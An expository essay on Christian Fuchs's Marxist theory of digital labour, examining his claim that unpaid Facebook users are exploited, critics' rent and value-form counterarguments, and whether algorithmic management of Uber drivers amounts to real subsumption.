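# Digital labour and Karl Marx: Christian Fuchs, platform work and the labour behind AI

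## What does Fuchs take from Marx?

Digital labour is a term from media studies for the paid and unpaid work that makes digital media and keeps them running. Since about 2010, Marxist scholars have debated whose work social media companies and other platforms profit from, and whether to call this exploitation. The central text in this debate is by Christian Fuchs, an Austrian media sociologist. Fuchs studied informatics in Vienna, held a chair at the University of Westminster in London until 2022 and then moved to Paderborn University in Germany. He is also an editor of *tripleC*, an open-access journal that has published much of the debate.

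In *Digital Labour and Karl Marx* (2014), Fuchs asks what digital labour is and how best to understand the conditions under which people do it. He criticises media research for focusing mostly on companies and their owners and neglecting workers. To correct this, he reconstructs the theory of value in Karl Marx's *Capital* (first volume 1867) and applies it to cases ranging from African mines to Facebook. The book's most disputed claim, that unpaid Facebook users are exploited workers, depends heavily on how he defines the theory's terms.

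### Value, labour-power and surplus value

Marx starts from the commodity, a good made for sale. A pair of boots has a use-value because it keeps feet dry. It also has a value, which for Marx is the average labour time needed to make such boots with current techniques, so a slow bootmaker's boots are not more valuable. Fuchs gives the example of a table that took several hours to make in the nineteenth century and now takes three minutes with advanced machinery. The table is as useful as before, but its value has fallen sharply. Value also differs from price. Fuchs accepts that nobody can calculate a price from a value, though he thinks labour time explains why a computer costs more than a computer mouse.

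Labour-power is the capacity to work, as distinct from the work done. Workers sell it for a wage. Its value, like that of any other commodity, is the labour time needed to produce it, which here means the labour time that goes into the food, housing, schooling and care that keep a worker and a family going. Marx calls wage workers free in a double sense. Nobody owns them, and they own no workshop or land to live from, so they have to sell their labour-power to somebody who does.

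Marx's theory of exploitation rests on the gap between what labour-power costs and what it can do. Suppose a bootmaker works an eight-hour day and each hour adds €20 of value to the boots. The goods she needs for a day embody four hours of labour, so her wage is €80. Leather and wear on the tools come to another €100. The day's boots are then worth

c + v + s = €100 + €80 + €80 = €260

where c is constant capital (equipment and materials, which pass their own value on to the product), v is variable capital (wages) and s is surplus value, the part the employer keeps. The four hours that cover her wage are necessary labour time. The other four are surplus labour time. The rate of exploitation is s/v, here €80/€80 or four hours over four hours: 100%. It differs from the rate of profit, which sets the same surplus against everything the employer laid out, s/(c + v). In this workshop that is €80/€180,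 about 44%.

The bootmaker sold her labour-power at its full value, so nobody cheated her. The surplus arose because a day's labour-power is worth four hours of labour and she worked for eight. Fuchs nonetheless calls the second half of the day "unpaid", as does Marx. Chris Land, a scholar of work and organisation at the University of Essex, objects to this wording in *From mineral mining to data mining*, a review of the book. Land points out that, on Marx's account, the employer pays for all the labour-power bought. Surplus value comes from the difference between the value of labour-power and the value it can produce, and Land argues that "unpaid labour" is at best a loose name for that difference. For a waged bootmaker, the two descriptions give the same number. They differ when there is no wage, because someone can then do unpaid work without having sold any labour-power.

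Fuchs also reads Marx, as the theorists Harry Cleaver and Jacques Bidet do, as saying that the split between wages and surplus depends on political power. He imagines a monopolist who sells computers for €500 each, with fixed costs of €100 per computer and unpaid workers held by armed force. The owner makes €400 per computer. A new government then brings in a minimum wage that adds €200 to the cost of each computer, though the method of assembly stays the same. The owner's profit halves unless he uses his monopoly to raise the price to €700. The example is limited, since a firm with competitors could not simply pass the wage on, but it shows why Fuchs treats pay and hours as results of a struggle.

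### Two ways to raise the surplus

An employer who wants more surplus labour from the bootmaker can have her work ten hours for the same wage. Surplus labour then rises to six hours and the rate of exploitation to 6/4, or 150%. Marx calls the surplus gained by lengthening the working day absolute surplus value. There are physical and legal limits to how long the working day can be.

Relative surplus value comes from shortening the necessary part of the working day. If bread, clothes and housing become cheaper to produce, the goods a bootmaker's wage buys may take three hours of labour to produce instead of four. He can work the same eight hours and live as before, while the rate of surplus value rises to 5/3, about 167%. Marx's own example is a cobbler who makes one pair of boots in a twelve-hour day. To make two pairs in the same time, he needs different tools, a different way of working,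 or both. Each pair then takes less labour, and once boots are cheaper, living costs fall for everyone who wears them. No single employer sets out to lower those costs. The first workshop with the new tools earns an extra profit because its boots take less labour than average and the market price has not yet fallen. Its rivals then copy it, and goods become cheaper.

A second pair of terms describes who controls the work and how. Formal subsumption means that an employer takes control of existing work without changing how it is done. For example, a merchant hires independent cobblers, supplies the leather, sets the hours and owns the finished boots, but each cobbler still cuts, stitches and nails a whole boot as before. Real subsumption means that the employer redesigns the work itself. The merchant splits bootmaking into separate tasks and buys stitching machines, which he runs at a speed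 he chooses. The cobbler now feeds a machine, and much of the control that a foreman used to exercise by giving orders is built into the equipment. Marx also includes the application of science to production in real subsumption, and Fuchs follows him.

In the book's glossary, however, Fuchs equates absolute surplus value with formal subsumption, and relative surplus value with real subsumption. They do tend to go together, since an employer who cannot change the technique can change little except the hours. But an employer can also install an assembly line and demand overtime, as Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones in China, does. Fuchs puts "formal subsumption" in the title of his Foxconn chapter because of the long hours, but elsewhere he describes the same factories as Taylorist, meaning that managers break each job into prescribed and standardised steps. By the definitions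 above, that is real subsumption combined with a long working day. It is safer to treat the length of the day and the design of the work as separate questions.

### From audience to prosumer

Fuchs applies Marx's analysis of mills and workshops to Facebook through an idea from Dallas Smythe, the communication scholar who taught the first course in the political economy of communications. As Fuchs recounts in *Dallas Smythe Today* (2012), Smythe accused Western Marxists of a blind spot in a 1977 article. They treated newspapers and television as means of spreading ideology and forgot to ask what these businesses sell. Smythe argued that commercial media sell audiences to advertisers, and he called what they sell the audience commodity. In his account, the programme is a "free lunch" that attracts people and keeps them watching. While they watch, they work for the makers of consumer goods by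 learning to want the products, and so market them to themselves.

Other Marxists objected quickly. Graham Murdock replied in 1978 that plenty of popular culture does not depend on advertising, and that the media also sell people explanations of why society is ordered as it is. Eileen Meehan drew attention to the ratings companies. Broadcasters in the 1980s could show advertisers only an estimate of the audience, not deliver the audience itself, and the firms that made the estimates favoured the viewers most likely to spend. Göran Bolin later concluded that the statisticians, not the viewers, were doing the work. Fuchs partly agrees with Meehan. He says that ratings firms set the price of the audience, but that the audience produces its value.

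He then argues that the internet has removed much of the difficulty. A platform does not need a sample, because it records what every user does. Besides watching, its users write posts, upload photographs and look up friends, leaving data at each step. Fuchs borrows the word "prosumer", a consumer who also produces, from the futurist Alvin Toffler. In 1980 Toffler welcomed prosumption as a step towards economic democracy, but Fuchs sees companies shifting work they used to pay for onto their customers. The audience commodity thus becomes the "prosumer commodity". In an interview, Flisfeder and Fuchs's *Digital Labour and the Internet Prosumer Commodity*, he lists its new features, including real-time surveillance, personalised advertisements and automated auctions that set the price of advertising space.

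The book is inconsistent about what the platform sells. In some passages it sells its users, in others their data, and in one a bundle that includes content, browsing records and the right to advertising space. These are different goods. A company can let an advertiser reach 30-year-old cyclists without handing over any records about them, in which case it sells ad placement that the data made more valuable. Smythe's theory was also unclear about what was sold, and the existence of user data does not resolve the problem.

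### Work, labour and digital labour

German has one everyday word, *Arbeit*, for what English calls "work" and "labour". Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, proposed in a footnote to *Capital* that "work" should mean the activity that makes useful things, and "labour" the activity that creates value and is measured only by quantity. *What is Digital Labour?* (Fuchs and Sevignani, 2013) bases its terminology on that footnote. Fuchs and Sevignani define work as the use of tools to transform nature or culture to meet human needs, which happens in every society. Labour is the form work takes in class societies, where the people who do it control neither the means nor the results. Marx called this lack of control alienation, and Fuchs identifies four things workers are alienated from: their own labour-power, the materials, the tools and the product.

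On this view, for example, somebody who posts a holiday photograph on Facebook performs digital labour, because the company owns the platform and profits from the data. If she posts the same photograph on Diaspora*, a non-commercial network that its community runs, she performs digital work. The distinction depends on who owns the platform, not on what she does there or how pleasant it feels.

Fuchs stretches Engels a little here. Engels was separating two aspects of the same activity. A bootmaker makes boots and, by the same motions, creates value. Fuchs mostly uses the words for two historical conditions: "work", which is permanent, and "labour", which a different society could abolish. This lets him call for an end to labour without calling for an end to work. It also widens the meaning of "labour" to include what a medieval serf does, because a lord takes part of the product, even though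 the serf produces no surplus value for a capitalist.

The definition of *digital* labour is wide as well. It covers all the labour that digital media need in order to exist and function. The workers may have different occupations, but the same industry exploits them. Fuchs allows for degrees, so a factory worker who assembles laptops half the time and cars the other half is 50% a digital worker and 100% an industrial one. Earlier writers had mostly reserved the term for unpaid users of social media, but Fuchs also includes workers much further back in the supply chain.

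| Workers | What they contribute | What keeps them at it, according to Fuchs |
|---|---|---|
| Enslaved miners in eastern Congo | Cassiterite, coltan and other minerals | Armed force |
| Foxconn assemblers in China | Phones, tablets, computers | Need for a wage, military-style drill |
| Software engineers in India | Outsourced software | Fear of losing the job, weak unions |
| Google engineers in California | Software and online services | Peer pressure, perks that keep staff on site |
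| Call centre agents | Sales and customer service | Need for a wage, constant monitoring |
| Social media users | Posts, contacts, data | Risk of social isolation |

The book's introduction adds a few more, among them the low-paid pieceworkers of Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks.

Treating these jobs as one chain connects the user of a phone or a search engine to work they never see, such as that of a miner in North Kivu who crawls out of a tunnel to find soldiers waiting to take his ore. Pay differs enormously along the chain. According to the figures that Land takes from the book, Foxconn paid some workers as little as 950 yuan a month, then about £95, for weeks that averaged 56 hours, while internet publishing in Google's home county paid an average of $269,258 in 2011. The annual gap is well over a hundredfold. India's software industry produced 7.5% of the country's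 GDP in 2012 with 0.6% of the country's workforce, and about three quarters of the work was for export. Including all these jobs is a real gain over a definition confined to Facebook users, because the first two rows of the table count against the belief that the information economy has left factories and forced labour behind.

One term now covers both slavery and leisure, although a miner who stops digging may be shot, while a user who closes the app may miss a social event. Fuchs knows that the relations differ, and his own summary makes a similar comparison of the forms of coercion. He defends the common term by writing that how widely to draw such a category is first of all a political choice, and he wants to stress that these workers have a common enemy. That may be a good reason for a coalition, but it does not show that the same mechanism produces a surplus in each case. Land finds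 the links between the forms of labour under-theorised. For instance, the book does not use the large research literature on global commodity chains.

The evidence is also uneven. The Facebook case study is the longest and most developed, while the chapters on other workers rely heavily on reports by campaign groups and the media. For overwork at Google, Fuchs relies on anonymous online job reviews, whose writers are self-selected. He emphasises 17 attempted suicides at Foxconn between January and August 2010, but Land notes that the company had over 900,000 employees in China, which puts the yearly rate below three per 100,000, against an official national suicide rate of 6.9. The comparison is rough, since factory workers are not representative of the whole population, but it shows that the number alone cannot support his argument. The long hours and low pay do not depend on that number.

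It is also hard to say where the chain stops. If digital labour is all the labour that digital media need, it includes the people who run power stations and the salvage workers who strip old computers for metal. Fuchs includes the salvage workers in principle but leaves them to other books. His percentages help with a factory worker who divides his week between making laptops and cars, but they are not much help with an electrician whose power supplies a server hall and a bakery through the same cable.

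## Do unpaid social media users produce surplus value?

Social media users are the group whose place in Fuchs's chain of digital labour other Marxists dispute most. Nobody hires them, and most would say they are relaxing. Fuchs argues in the book's fourth chapter that they still produce surplus value. His argument adds a stage to Marx's account of how capital grows.

Like the bootmaker's employer, a platform that lives on advertising begins by buying equipment, here servers and software (c), and hiring staff (v1). But what the staff build is a service that the company gives away. Users then spend time on it, which Fuchs labels v2, and leave behind posts, contacts and records of what they did. The company sells advertisers a commodity made from these, for more than c + v1:

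money → c and v1 → free platform → users' time (v2) → data commodity → more money

Fuchs writes that staff produce part of the surplus value in that commodity and users produce the rest. He then gives the rate of profit as p/(c + v1 + v2), where p is profit. Without noting the change, he now uses v2 to mean users' wages, which are zero, rather than the time they put in. If Facebook paid its users, v2 would rise and profit would fall, so Fuchs regards the free service as a way of outsourcing work. With no wage, all of a user's time online is surplus labour and the rate of exploitation, s/v, tends to infinity, which Fuchs calls "infinite exploitation".

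Kaan Kangal (2016), in *The Karl Marx Problem in Contemporary New Media Economy*, points out that a fraction with a denominator of zero is undefined, not infinite. Fuchs can avoid this by combining staff and users in one ratio, s/(v1 + v2), but that ratio does not measure how much of the surplus comes from users. Someone who opens Facebook once a year and someone who uses it six hours a day would also both have an infinite rate, so the rate cannot measure how much the company takes from either.

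### The Facebook sums

Fuchs illustrates the argument with Facebook in 2011. The company had told the US securities regulator that people spent 10.5 billion minutes a day on the site. That is 63.875 billion hours a year, equal to the work of about 35.5 million full-time workers at 1,800 hours each.

Fuchs's multiplication is right, but he dates the starting figure to January 2011 when it is from January 2012. VentureBeat reported that it was 57% higher than a year before, which puts January 2011 at about 6.7 billion minutes a day. The total for 2011 should therefore fall between the totals those two rates would give. The starting figure also excludes phone use, according to Adweek's *Users spent more than 10.5B total minutes per day on Facebook*. The next few pages of the book contain other slips.

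| | In the book | Reworked |
|---|---|---|
| Users' hours in 2011 | 63.875 billion, later 64.99 billion | 41 to 64 billion, without phones |
| Full-time equivalents | 35.5 million, later "more than 35 billion" | 23 to 35.5 million |
| Facebook's profit | $1.756 billion, later $1 billion | Both correct: before and after tax |
| Rate of exploitation if the service counts as a wage | 111.3% | 89.8% |

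Thirty-five billion workers would have been about five times the world's population. The last row comes from an alternative that Fuchs offers for discussion, in which the platform is a good that users receive in place of a wage. Everything Facebook spends on the platform then counts as their pay, and the rate of exploitation is profit divided by costs, 1.756/1.955, or 89.8%. Fuchs inverted this fraction. Even when corrected, it is an odd measure, because profit divided by costs is the rate of profit, and the costs include the staff who sell advertisements, whose work no user consumes.

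Two of Fuchs's conclusions still hold. Facebook was extremely profitable, and its users spent far more time on the site than its employees spent working. Facebook had 3,976 employees in mid-2012. If each worked 1,800 hours a year, even the lower estimate of user time is more than 5,000 times their total. But as Kangal says, multiplying the number of users by the hours they spend cannot prove that the company exploits them. Fuchs has to assume from the start that those hours are value-creating labour.

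Fuchs (2015) tried again in *Against Divisiveness*, using figures for 2012. He adds 98.8 billion user hours to 9.9 million staff hours, estimates wages at 11% of revenue, and so treats 11% of staff time as paid. Dividing unpaid hours by paid ones gives a finite rate, 90,973. However, he counts $1.57 billion of share-based compensation as a payout to shareholders, though most of it was staff pay. Facebook, now Meta, recorded $1.3 billion in a single quarter for employees' restricted stock and the payroll tax on it. If all $1.57 billion is counted as wages, and equipment costs are excluded because equipment adds no new value, Facebook paid for about 80% of its staff's hours and the rate falls to roughly 12,500. The rate is also sensitive to staff numbers, since sacking half the staff would about double it even if users spent no more time online.

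### No wage, no boss

A common reply to Fuchs is that users do get paid, in the form of a free service. Following Göran Bolin, he answers that access to Facebook is not a wage because, unlike money, it can't be exchanged for food or almost anything else. This seems right, but it creates a difficulty for him, because in Marx's terms people who receive no wage have sold no labour-power.

Michael Lebowitz had already made this objection to Smythe in 1986. In his reading of Marx, surplus value arises where workers have handed over control of their labour-power and must work longer than it takes to cover their wage, and audiences meet neither condition. Edward Comor (2015), in *Revisiting Marx’s value theory*, adds that the wage contract turns otherwise unmeasurable human activity into something a capitalist can count and compare. He also asks how the extreme exploitation Fuchs describes could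 continue when Facebook covers none of its users' living costs and someone else has to.

Fuchs calls the insistence that productive workers must earn a wage "wage-labour fetishism". He points out that the first volume of *Capital* defines a productive worker as one who produces surplus value for a capitalist, without mentioning a wage. The same chapter introduces the "collective worker", meaning everyone who contributes to a joint product that a capitalist controls, and Fuchs counts users among them. He acknowledges that Marx calls commercial workers unproductive in other manuscripts, but gives the first volume more weight because Marx published and revised it himself. That is a fair way to weigh the texts, though a definition that does not mention wages does not necessarily include people who were never hired.

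Fuchs also argues against his critics that if only wage workers can be exploited, then slaves and women who do unpaid housework are not exploited. But a lord exploits a serf who produces no surplus value for any capitalist, so a critic can deny that users produce surplus value and still hold that slaves are exploited. Slavery is also an awkward example for Fuchs. He writes that for Marx all of a slave's work is unpaid, but in the passage he quotes, Marx says that it only *appears* so, because the slave spends part of the day replacing the cost of his own upkeep. A slave-owner has to feed his slaves, so the example doesn't answer Comor's question about who feeds the users.

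Fuchs accepts that the risk of isolation is a much milder form of compulsion than the threat of violence, but he adds that Facebook's dominance gives people few other places to go. This pressure gets people onto the platform and keeps them there, but it does not set their tasks or hours as a foreman would.

The media scholar David Hesmondhalgh compared Facebook users to teenagers who practise football unpaid, though the football industry later recruits from among them. Fuchs has a good answer, which is that no company sells the practice session, whereas Facebook sells something made from what its users do. His strike example is less convincing. He says that if Facebook's staff walked out, the site would stay up and go on selling advertisements, but if its users left, it would have nothing to sell. That is true, but a business can depend on people who do not produce its profit. A supermarket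 would not last long without customers, and Comor recalls a passage in which Marx jokes that thieves have done wonders for the quality of locks.

Fuchs has a political reason for resisting the word "unproductive", which he calls a slur. Soviet national accounts classed services, education and housework as unproductive, and jobs with many women paid less. This is a good reason to use the word carefully, but in Marx it does not mean useless. Kangal gives the example of a teacher who is productive for the owner of a private school but unproductive in relation to her pupils.

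### Hours and prices

Adam Arvidsson and Elanor Colleoni argue against Fuchs that labour time no longer governs value on social media, where value depends on people's emotional attachment to brands and the expectations of financial markets. They divided Facebook's 2010 profit of $355 million among its users and got about 70 cents each, which in their view is hardly infinite exploitation. Fuchs replies that they have confused value with price. By his reasoning, if 500 million people each spend 90 hours a year on the site, they perform 45 billion hours of labour, which the company has exploited whether or not the data ever sell. He adds that emotional attachments also take time to build. In his view, Facebook's stock market valuation, $70 billion in June 2012 against a yearly profit of $1 billion, was a bet on future profits and not a source of value.

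Fuchs is right that Marx separates value from price, but if the two differ too much, value stops explaining anything. Facebook's revenue in 2011 was $3.711 billion. Divided among Fuchs's 35.5 million full-time workers, that is about $105 each for a year's work, before deducting any of Facebook's costs. Fuchs says that platforms sell only part of the data they collect. In that case, the number of hours reveals very little about where the $3.7 billion came from.

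Facebook gains when users spend longer on the platform, because it can show them more advertisements, whereas a boot workshop gains by making each pair in less time. In *The Digital Labour Theory of Value and Karl Marx*, Fuchs calculates the value of one advertising space by dividing the minutes a group of users spends on the platform by the number of advertisements they see. At the 12.4 minutes a day that Adweek reports for the average user, ten advertisements would be worth 1.24 minutes each and twenty would be worth 0.62, so the total is 12.4 minutes either way. Yet Fuchs says that targeting produces relative surplus value by fitting more advertisements into the same minutes. In Marx's theory, relative surplus value comes from shortening the paid part of the working day, and the users Fuchs describes have no paid part to shorten.

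Fuchs offers some evidence from prices. In June 2012 he asked Google's advertising tool what it would cost to reach people who searched for Michael Jackson, and then for Cat Power, a much less famous singer. The estimate for Jackson was 112 to 137 clicks a day for €900 to €1,100. For Cat Power it was about four or five clicks for €31 to €38. Fuchs takes this as a sign that Marx's law of value holds online, because people put more time into searching for Jackson. But Google could sell more clicks on Jackson's name only at about the same price, roughly €8 each. The most expensive search terms he lists are insurance, loans and mortgages, where one new customer can be worth a great deal to the advertiser.

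Kangal prefers to treat user activity as a raw material, like the water that turns a mill. It costs the owner nothing and becomes a commodity only after paid workers and their machines have processed it. Old rags are a closer comparison than water, since people wrote the posts. Paper mills used to make paper from rags, but the people who had worn the clothes were not working for the mill.

Kangal also argues, less convincingly, that infinite exploitation would prevent the fall in the rate of profit that Marx expected. Spending on servers and staff can lower the rate even if users are never paid. By Fuchs's figures, Facebook's profit fell from 89.8% of its costs in 2011 to about 12% in 2012, the year of the large share payments to staff. This is also a problem for Fuchs, who credits the high profits of 2011 to unpaid users, because users were still unpaid in 2012.

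### Rent or transport?

Most recent writers on the subject say that Facebook's profit is rent, a payment out of value created elsewhere rather than by its users. In a recent *tripleC* article, *Value and Productive Labour in the Era of Digital Technologies*, Søren Bøgh Sørensen finds this view in books by Nick Srnicek, Cecilia Rikap, Tim Christiaens, and Paško Bilić and colleagues.

Suppose the owner of a boot workshop makes a surplus of €80 a day and spends €8 of it on Facebook advertisements. Rent theorists see the €8 as part of the surplus that the bootmakers produced, while Fuchs sees it as the price of a separate commodity with its own labour in it. The anthropologist Jakob Rigi argues briefly for the rent view in *From Whom Does Facebook Extract Exchange Value?*, published in Work in Progress as a reply to Chris Land and Steffen Böhm, who had argued that users work for Facebook for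 free. In Marx, industrialists, bankers and landowners draw profit, interest and rent from one pool of surplus value. Rigi says that Facebook's own staff add a little to this pool and that the company takes out far more. He argues that people also spend time and effort using banks, but nobody thinks they produce the banks' interest. He also concludes that a Facebook owned by its users would still live off other people's labour if it sold advertisements.

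Rigi and Robert Prey later argued that information has no value at all, because copying it costs almost nothing. This is harder to defend, since the first copy can take years of work, and a seller can spread that cost over all the copies. The rent theory does not depend on this claim. Bruce Robinson and John Michael Roberts reach a similar conclusion by placing advertising in circulation, the buying and selling of existing goods, where, on their reading, labour creates no value.

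Fuchs replies that land can earn rent without anybody working on it, whereas Facebook earns nothing unless people keep using it. But the landlord of a shopping centre also depends on a steady stream of visitors, and Ursula Huws compares online advertising space to a billboard, whose rent depends on who goes past. Fuchs also notes that a tenant usually uses rented property for production, while advertisements help to sell finished goods. This difference is real, but it also places advertising in circulation, where Robinson and Roberts say it belongs.

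Fuchs tries to solve this problem with an exception that Marx made for transport workers. Marx held that they add value to finished goods because moving goods to where people can use them makes them more useful. Fuchs argues that advertisements carry "use-value promises", claims about how a product will improve the buyer's life, and that Facebook's staff and users transport these promises to consumers. On his account, users are therefore productive transport workers. But showing people an advertisement does not move the product. Users also mostly deliver the promises to themselves, which makes them recipients rather than transport workers.

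The argument also conflicts with *Digital Labour and Karl Marx*. According to the later interview with Flisfeder and Fuchs, an iPhone costs several times as much as an Acer phone partly because advertising and branding labour has added value to it. According to the book, branding lets a company charge a price *above* the value of its product. If the book is right, users who help spread a brand help the company charge more, but this is not evidence that they have added value.

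Sørensen nevertheless thinks that users can produce value, though he rejects Fuchs's argument for it. He agrees with Comor that "productive" means very little once it covers almost everything people do. He starts from value-form theory, a reading of Marx in which no activity creates value by its nature. Labour counts as producing value when its product sells on a market. To avoid reducing value to supply and demand, he follows Isaak Rubin, a Soviet economist of the 1920s, who held that the market confirms a product's value but the average labour time needed to make it still determines how much value there is to confirm.

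On this view, a job can become productive without changing. A cashier employed by a supermarket only helps to sell its goods, but if an agency hires out the same cashier, her labour becomes a service that the agency sells, and so it produces value. Sørensen thinks advertising can change status in the same way. A platform uses data from its users to work on a blank space until it can offer an advertiser a particular kind of person, rather than just renting the space out. As long as users' activity goes into a commodity that the company sells for profit, he sees no reason why their lack of a wage should matter, any more than it does for unpaid interns. He adds that the engineers who designed the "Like" button are in effect managing users, because they steer them towards producing data that sell.

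The first half of this argument is persuasive. If a company employs people to build a targeted advertising service and sells it at a profit, it is hard to see why their labour should differ from a bootmaker's just because the product is an advertisement. The step from staff to users is much weaker. Sørensen's cashier earns a wage in both versions of his example. He also quotes a draft in which Marx says that every productive worker is a wage-labourer, then argues that productive workers need no wage, so here he is revising Marx. The intern is a better example, but an intern does tasks that the firm sets and might otherwise pay for. Somebody looking at a cousin's wedding photographs is not replacing a paid worker. If supplying useful data is enough, then supermarket customers with loyalty cards are productive workers too, and Comor's complaint applies again. Rubin's condition is also hard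 to apply, since it is not clear what the average necessary time for looking at wedding photographs would be.

Sørensen's argument fits another case from Fuchs's book much better. Facebook once asked its users to translate the site into other languages without pay. The work has a definite product, and a professional translator's hours give some idea of how long it should take. Facebook would otherwise have had to pay somebody to do it.

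## Does algorithmic management bring gig work under real subsumption?

Unlike Facebook's users, people who drive or deliver through an app get paid, so the debate about them is more about how a company controls their work than whether it profits from it. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, price, monitor and evaluate work, as a foreman or minicab dispatcher used to do. Marxists disagree about whether this software only puts capital in charge of driving that is otherwise unchanged (formal subsumption) or redesigns the work itself (real subsumption). The answer depends on the stage of the ride.

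### From job offer to deactivation

The case for real subsumption is strongest when rides are assigned. Minicab dispatchers used to call drivers over the radio, but software can now match thousands of drivers to passengers across a whole city, which no dispatcher with a radio could do. This reorganises the workforce, though each driver still does much the same thing. Drivers can accept or decline a trip, but refusing or missing platform work can reduce what workers are offered later. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, a study of Uber in the UK by Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), drivers said they suspected the system of sending them fewer trips after a refusal. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully cut couriers' access to shifts if they had missed work, even through illness or a strike, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig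 Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*.

When Uber arrived in the UK, fares depended on time and distance, and the company kept a fixed 20%, later 25%. Since 2023 its software has set the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, based on the location, the hour, the chance of a cancellation and factors that Uber does not disclose. New prices do not change how drivers drive, just as a merchant who changes the rate for a pair of boots does not change how the cobbler makes them. But the prices do steer drivers towards certain places and hours. In 2024 Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was working on targeting different trips to different drivers according to their behaviour.

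The app then suggests a route. Harry Braverman, who revived Marx's analysis of the workplace in the 1970s, argued that managers take over the planning of work and leave workers only the execution (Qin and Cheon, 2026, *Labor, Capital, and Machine*). Navigation software fits this description. London's black-cab drivers have to memorise the city's streets to get a licence, while Uber drivers do not. But any minicab driver can buy a satnav, so the platform is not the only cause of this loss of skill. A suggested route also leaves drivers to decide how to steer and brake, whereas a Taylorist manager would prescribe each movement at a bench.

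Uber could never afford to put a foreman in every car, but passengers supervise drivers for free by rating them after each ride. Simet and Bacciarelli report that drivers in a dozen countries accepted rides they thought unsafe because a refusal could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk.

The last stage is deactivation, when the company shuts a driver out of the app. When Human Rights Watch surveyed people doing platform work in Texas, almost one in three reported that an algorithm had shut them out at some point. The company later cleared nearly half of them. Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 over automated dismissals. Sacking people requires no change in how they work, so deactivation fits formal subsumption, even if software makes it much faster.

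### Piece wages and waiting time

In the chapter on piece wages in *Capital*, Marx describes how an employer can get effort out of people without watching them. He treats the piece wage as a time wage in another form. Suppose the bootmaker who earns €80 for eight hours makes four pairs in that time. Her employer can pay her €20 a pair instead, and the surplus stays the same. But she now has her own reasons to hurry and stay late, and the employer can refuse to pay for a bad pair. If everyone in the trade speeds up to five pairs a day, he can cut the rate to €16, and she works harder for the same €80.

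Ride apps also pay by the piece. If a driver logs in for ten hours and spends six of them collecting and carrying passengers, at $20 an hour, she makes $120, or $12 for each hour she was available. If the platform signs up more drivers, passengers get a car sooner, but her paid time may fall to five hours. She then makes $10 an hour, although the pay for a trip has not changed. A taxi firm that paid by the hour would bear the cost of the idle time and have a reason to stop hiring. Even the owner of a boot workshop loses something when the leather arrives late, because his machines stand idle. The platform avoids this loss because the drivers supply the cars.

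Unpaid waiting does not quite lengthen the working day in Marx's sense, since nobody gets a ride during it. Lorenzo Cini of University College Dublin argues that platform work extracts surplus value in a way that is neither absolute nor relative, and he finds those two forms more clearly in the textile and clothing industry. Waiting could plausibly be a separate category, but it may not need one. A driver who needs $120 a day has to be available for ten hours to earn it, so the platform gets ten hours of availability while paying for six hours of driving.

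### Employer, merchant or agent?

Colombini and Emediato, in *Technological Developments and Capitalist Subsumption*, see platforms as the current form of real subsumption. They argue that since the 1980s capital has relied less on outside discipline and more on workers who see themselves as small companies and discipline themselves. Many drivers do talk this way. But a self-employed plumber with a mortgage also disciplines himself, even though capital hasn't reorganised how he works, so self-discipline alone is not enough to show real subsumption.

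Qin and Cheon's survey of workplace research contains better arguments for real subsumption. Richard Edwards divided control into direction, evaluation and discipline, and used the term "technical control" for control that managers build into machinery, as on an assembly line. A ride app directs, evaluates and disciplines drivers through software. Andrew Friedman argued that employers sometimes give workers leeway to use their initiative for the employer's benefit, so a driver who chooses her own hours may still be under the platform's control.

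In *Rediscovering the cash nexus, again* (2020), Simon Joyce, who studies employment at the University of Leeds, places most platform work short of real subsumption, between formal subsumption and what Marx called transitional forms. In transitional forms, producers still work for themselves, but someone who supplies them with money, materials or access to a market takes a surplus from them. Marx's examples include Indian peasants who fell under the power of merchants. Joyce puts Upwork, a platform for freelancers, near the transitional forms and Uber closer to full formal subsumption. He argues that the usual triangle of worker, client and platform is really an ordinary company with a workforce and customers, and that the company's power comes from capital, not clever algorithms.

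Joyce's main evidence is that platform workers organise quickly, mostly over pay, and direct their anger at the platform more than at individual clients. This shows who has power over their income, but it doesn't establish an employment relationship, since dairy farmers also protest against supermarkets that don't employ them. He may also place Uber too far along the scale of subsumption. The cobblers in Marx's account of formal subsumption work fixed hours with the merchant's leather, whereas Uber drivers bring their own cars and log in when they like. A hybrid description seems more accurate because drivers keep their tools and choose their hours, while the company dictates the terms and software has reorganised the dispatching.

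Fuchs applies "formal subsumption" to factory work as well. The title of his Foxconn chapter pairs it with "primitive accumulation", Marx's term for the process that drives peasants off the land and leaves them with only their labour-power to sell. Fuchs argues that this is happening in China, where the government's appropriation of rural land created 40 million landless peasants between 2001 and 2005. Many young people from the countryside ended up at Foxconn. Its basic wage in Shenzhen in 2010 was 1,200 yuan a month, about half the living wage calculated by the campaign group SACOM. Workers at one Shenzhen plant averaged 120 hours of overtime a month in 2008, and a plant in Taiyuan paid nothing for overtime beyond 80 hours.

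If long hours are enough for the label, it fits Uber and Foxconn equally well, even though they differ mainly in how closely managers prescribe the work. Fuchs's account of why people work such hours is more useful. Workers need the overtime when their basic wage doesn't cover the cost of living, and a driver on $12 an hour stays logged in for the same reason.

A third view is that the platform is an agent that finds customers for independent drivers and takes a commission. Some Marxists hold a critical version, close to the rent theory of Facebook, in which the platform takes a cut of drivers' income without organising production. The agency view was more plausible when Uber took a fixed share, since a higher fare then always meant more for the driver. It is harder to maintain now that Uber sets the fare and the driver's pay separately and bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid,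 terms that few people would accept from an agent.

### Uber's pay in the UK

Binns and colleagues tested what happened to drivers when Uber introduced this pricing. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit, helped drivers use data protection law to obtain their Uber records. The researchers analysed over 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024, and drivers helped decide what to measure. One question was what counts as working time. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a ruling that working time includes time spent logged in and available, but Uber still pays only from when a driver accepts a trip until the passenger gets out.

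| Average before drivers' costs, adjusted for inflation | Year before the new pricing | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour logged in | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour from acceptance to drop-off | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Paid share of logged-in time (first row divided by second) | 60% | 53% |

At the start, the drivers were paid for about six hours in ten, close to the invented example. Pay per logged-in hour fell by 14%, and about four fifths of that fall came from longer waiting rather than lower pay for time on trips. Of the 114 drivers with records throughout both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

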